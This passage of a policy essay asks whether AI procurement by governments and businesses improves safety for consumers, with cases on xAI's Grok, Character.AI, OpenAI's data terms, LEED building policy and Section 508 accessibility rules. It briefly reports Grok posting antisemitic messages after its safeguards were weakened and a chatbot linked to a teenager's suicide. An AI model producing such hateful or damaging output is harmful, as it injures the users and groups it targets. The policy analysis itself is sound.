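Less than two months later, Grok posted the antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed a change to software that passed instructions to the chatbot on X, and said the change was independent of the underlying model. If so, Azure customers would not have been affected, and Microsoft's controls could not have prevented the posts. A developer can weaken the safeguards on a consumer chatbot without changing the version that a cloud provider has checked.

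Microsoft would have had more influence on the consumer product if it had required tests of the underlying model before hosting it, and if xAI had changed the model in response. A security requirement covering every copy of the model's weights would also have applied beyond Azure. Cloud providers have some incentive to set such requirements, because a scandal could embarrass them. But they also want to offer popular models, and they lose sales if a rival hosts a model they refused.

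### Character.AI and the app stores

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters and historical figures. Most of its users are individuals, and many reach it through Apple's or Google's app store. The stores set conditions that can affect every user of an app, so they might seem to do for consumers what a purchasing department does for a bank. Google, for instance, requires apps that generate AI content to let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

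These are conditions of distribution rather than purchase, and they concern the product much more than the developer's process. An app store reviewer can check that a reporting button works, but the review would not show whether the developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities or how many engineers could copy it. Character.AI has also used other developers' models since 2024, so some of the relevant tests would have to happen at another company.

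The largest known change at Character.AI followed pressure from families and governments. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families sued later, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how their chatbots affected children. The next month Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, citing questions from regulators and recent news reports.

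California adopted a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, the same month. Its requirements include a procedure for conversations about suicide and reminders to children that they are talking to a machine. These rules address the harm that a companion chatbot company is most likely to cause. They would not require the company to publish a framework for managing the risks of weapons or cyberattacks, and its estimated revenue is well below the $500 million threshold at which SB 53 would require one.

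Character.AI is therefore a poor example of a frontier developer that escaped buyers' scrutiny. If it builds on another company's model, frontier safety depends mainly on whether that company tested the model. Character.AI could ask for evidence of testing, but no corporate customer is pressing it to, and at its size it would have limited power to insist.

### OpenAI's shared models and separate terms

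Spillover to consumers looks more likely at OpenAI. The company sells to both consumers and businesses, so testing a shared model and controlling its weights more tightly benefits both groups.

OpenAI's data terms show how easily a developer can treat the same two groups differently. The table gives the company's general approach in 2025, which had exceptions for legal and security reasons.

| Term | Individual ChatGPT accounts | Business products |
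|---|---|---|
| Use of conversations in training | Allowed unless the user opts out | Not allowed by default |
| Retention | Saved chats stay until the user deletes them, and deletion normally takes up to 30 days | API logs normally last up to 30 days. Approved API customers can have no retention, and Enterprise administrators can set the period |
| Checking compliance | No comparable audit right | Data processing agreement provides for evidence and audits |

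A bank's right to audit an AI developer rests partly on law and partly on the bank's bargaining power. European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another organisation to let that organisation verify compliance. Individuals also have legal rights over their personal data, such as access and deletion, but these do not include a right to have OpenAI audited.

This difference mattered in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025 a federal court ordered the company to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected individual accounts, including paid ones, and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers with a no-retention agreement. Consumers who deleted a chat that summer therefore could not rely on OpenAI's usual 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats. The obligation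 to keep new data ended in September.

Developers can also give products different safeguards without training a second model. Sacra reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only through restricted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A test of the underlying model's capabilities would cover both products, but a test of whether Fable refuses a dangerous request would provide little evidence about Mythos.

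A buyer who wants to help consumers would therefore do better to ask for tests of the underlying model and protection of its weights than for stricter filters in the buyer's own service. However, OpenAI's shared testing does not show that business customers caused it, since the company also needs those tests to follow its own framework and comply with laws that cover its consumer products.

### Green buildings in California

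Evidence that government purchasing can change private behaviour comes from an unrelated market, construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government green procurement spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be environmentally friendly, as rated by the US Green Building Council's LEED standard. Private developers did not have to follow these policies, so their use of LEED measured the spillover.

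The main difficulty is that a city with many environmentally minded residents might both adopt such a policy and attract green private buildings. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared cities with similar characteristics (matching) and followed the same places over time (panel data). In a hypothetical pair of similar cities, private LEED projects might rise from two to eight a year in the city with a policy and from two to five in the city without one. The second city's increase suggests that three of the first city's six extra projects would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect would be three projects a year.

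The study also used instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that makes a city more likely to adopt a policy but does not otherwise affect private builders, which helps separate the policy's effect from residents' preferences. It works only if the factor has no other effect on builders, which is usually hard to prove. Together, these methods make the study much stronger evidence than the sequence of dates at xAI.

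Simcoe and Toffel found that the policies increased private use of LEED. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* adds that suppliers also invested in professional expertise, which may explain the spillover. Architects have little reason to learn a standard that no client requests, and clients hesitate to request one that few architects know. A city government that needs a LEED building gives architects a reason to learn the standard, and they can then offer the same skill to private clients. Simcoe and Toffel's conclusion is about standards that need this kind of coordinated investment by different groups.

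Frontier safety testing has a similar supply problem. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the work requires expensive specialists and secure facilities. If federal contracts paid for more testing capacity, a developer with mostly consumer revenue could use it too. Suppose a suitable test costs $20 million and the developer values the benefit to its reputation at $10 million. It would not buy the test, but it would if a larger testing industry cut the price to $5 million.

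Demand is less encouraging. A private landlord can advertise a LEED rating to tenants and may save on energy, but a chatbot user, like a corporate buyer, gains little personally from a test for severe misuse and may never hear of it. For the Californian result to carry over to AI, governments would need to use a public standard that other customers could recognise, and consumer developers would need some reason to want the rating. The government's testing framework is confidential, so it does not meet the first condition.

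### Accessible technology and weak compliance

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, the federal rule on accessible technology that Tillipman cites, is a closer precedent. Vendors had to document how well their products met the standard. She argues that other public bodies and companies began asking for the same documents, which became a credential across the market. Her account is plausible, but she offers no figures on how much private products improved.

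Compliance has been poor even inside the government. In GSA's assessment for fiscal 2023, more than 20 years after the purchasing rules took effect, agencies scored an average of less than 2 out of 5 for how well their technology met the standard. The law has done more to create demand for evidence of accessibility than to make technology accessible. Vendors usually complete the accessibility documents themselves, and an agency that lacks time or expertise may not check them.

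Accessibility is also weak in the wider market. In 2025, WebAIM, a non-profit group at Utah State University, ran an automated check on the home pages of a million popular websites and found that 94.8% had at least one failure under the main accessibility guidelines. One line of pale text counts as a failure, so this does not mean that nearly all the sites were unusable. The figure might have been worse without Section 508, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that federal purchasing made accessibility a normal feature of everything people use.

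The Section 508 approach should carry over best to practices that a developer builds into a model shared by all its customers, because building a second model would be expensive. But checking would have to be better than it has been for accessibility, because chatbot users cannot discover that a developer skipped a test the way blind users can discover a broken button and complain about it. If agencies accepted a form that the developer filled out itself, consumers could end up with the same form and no additional testing.
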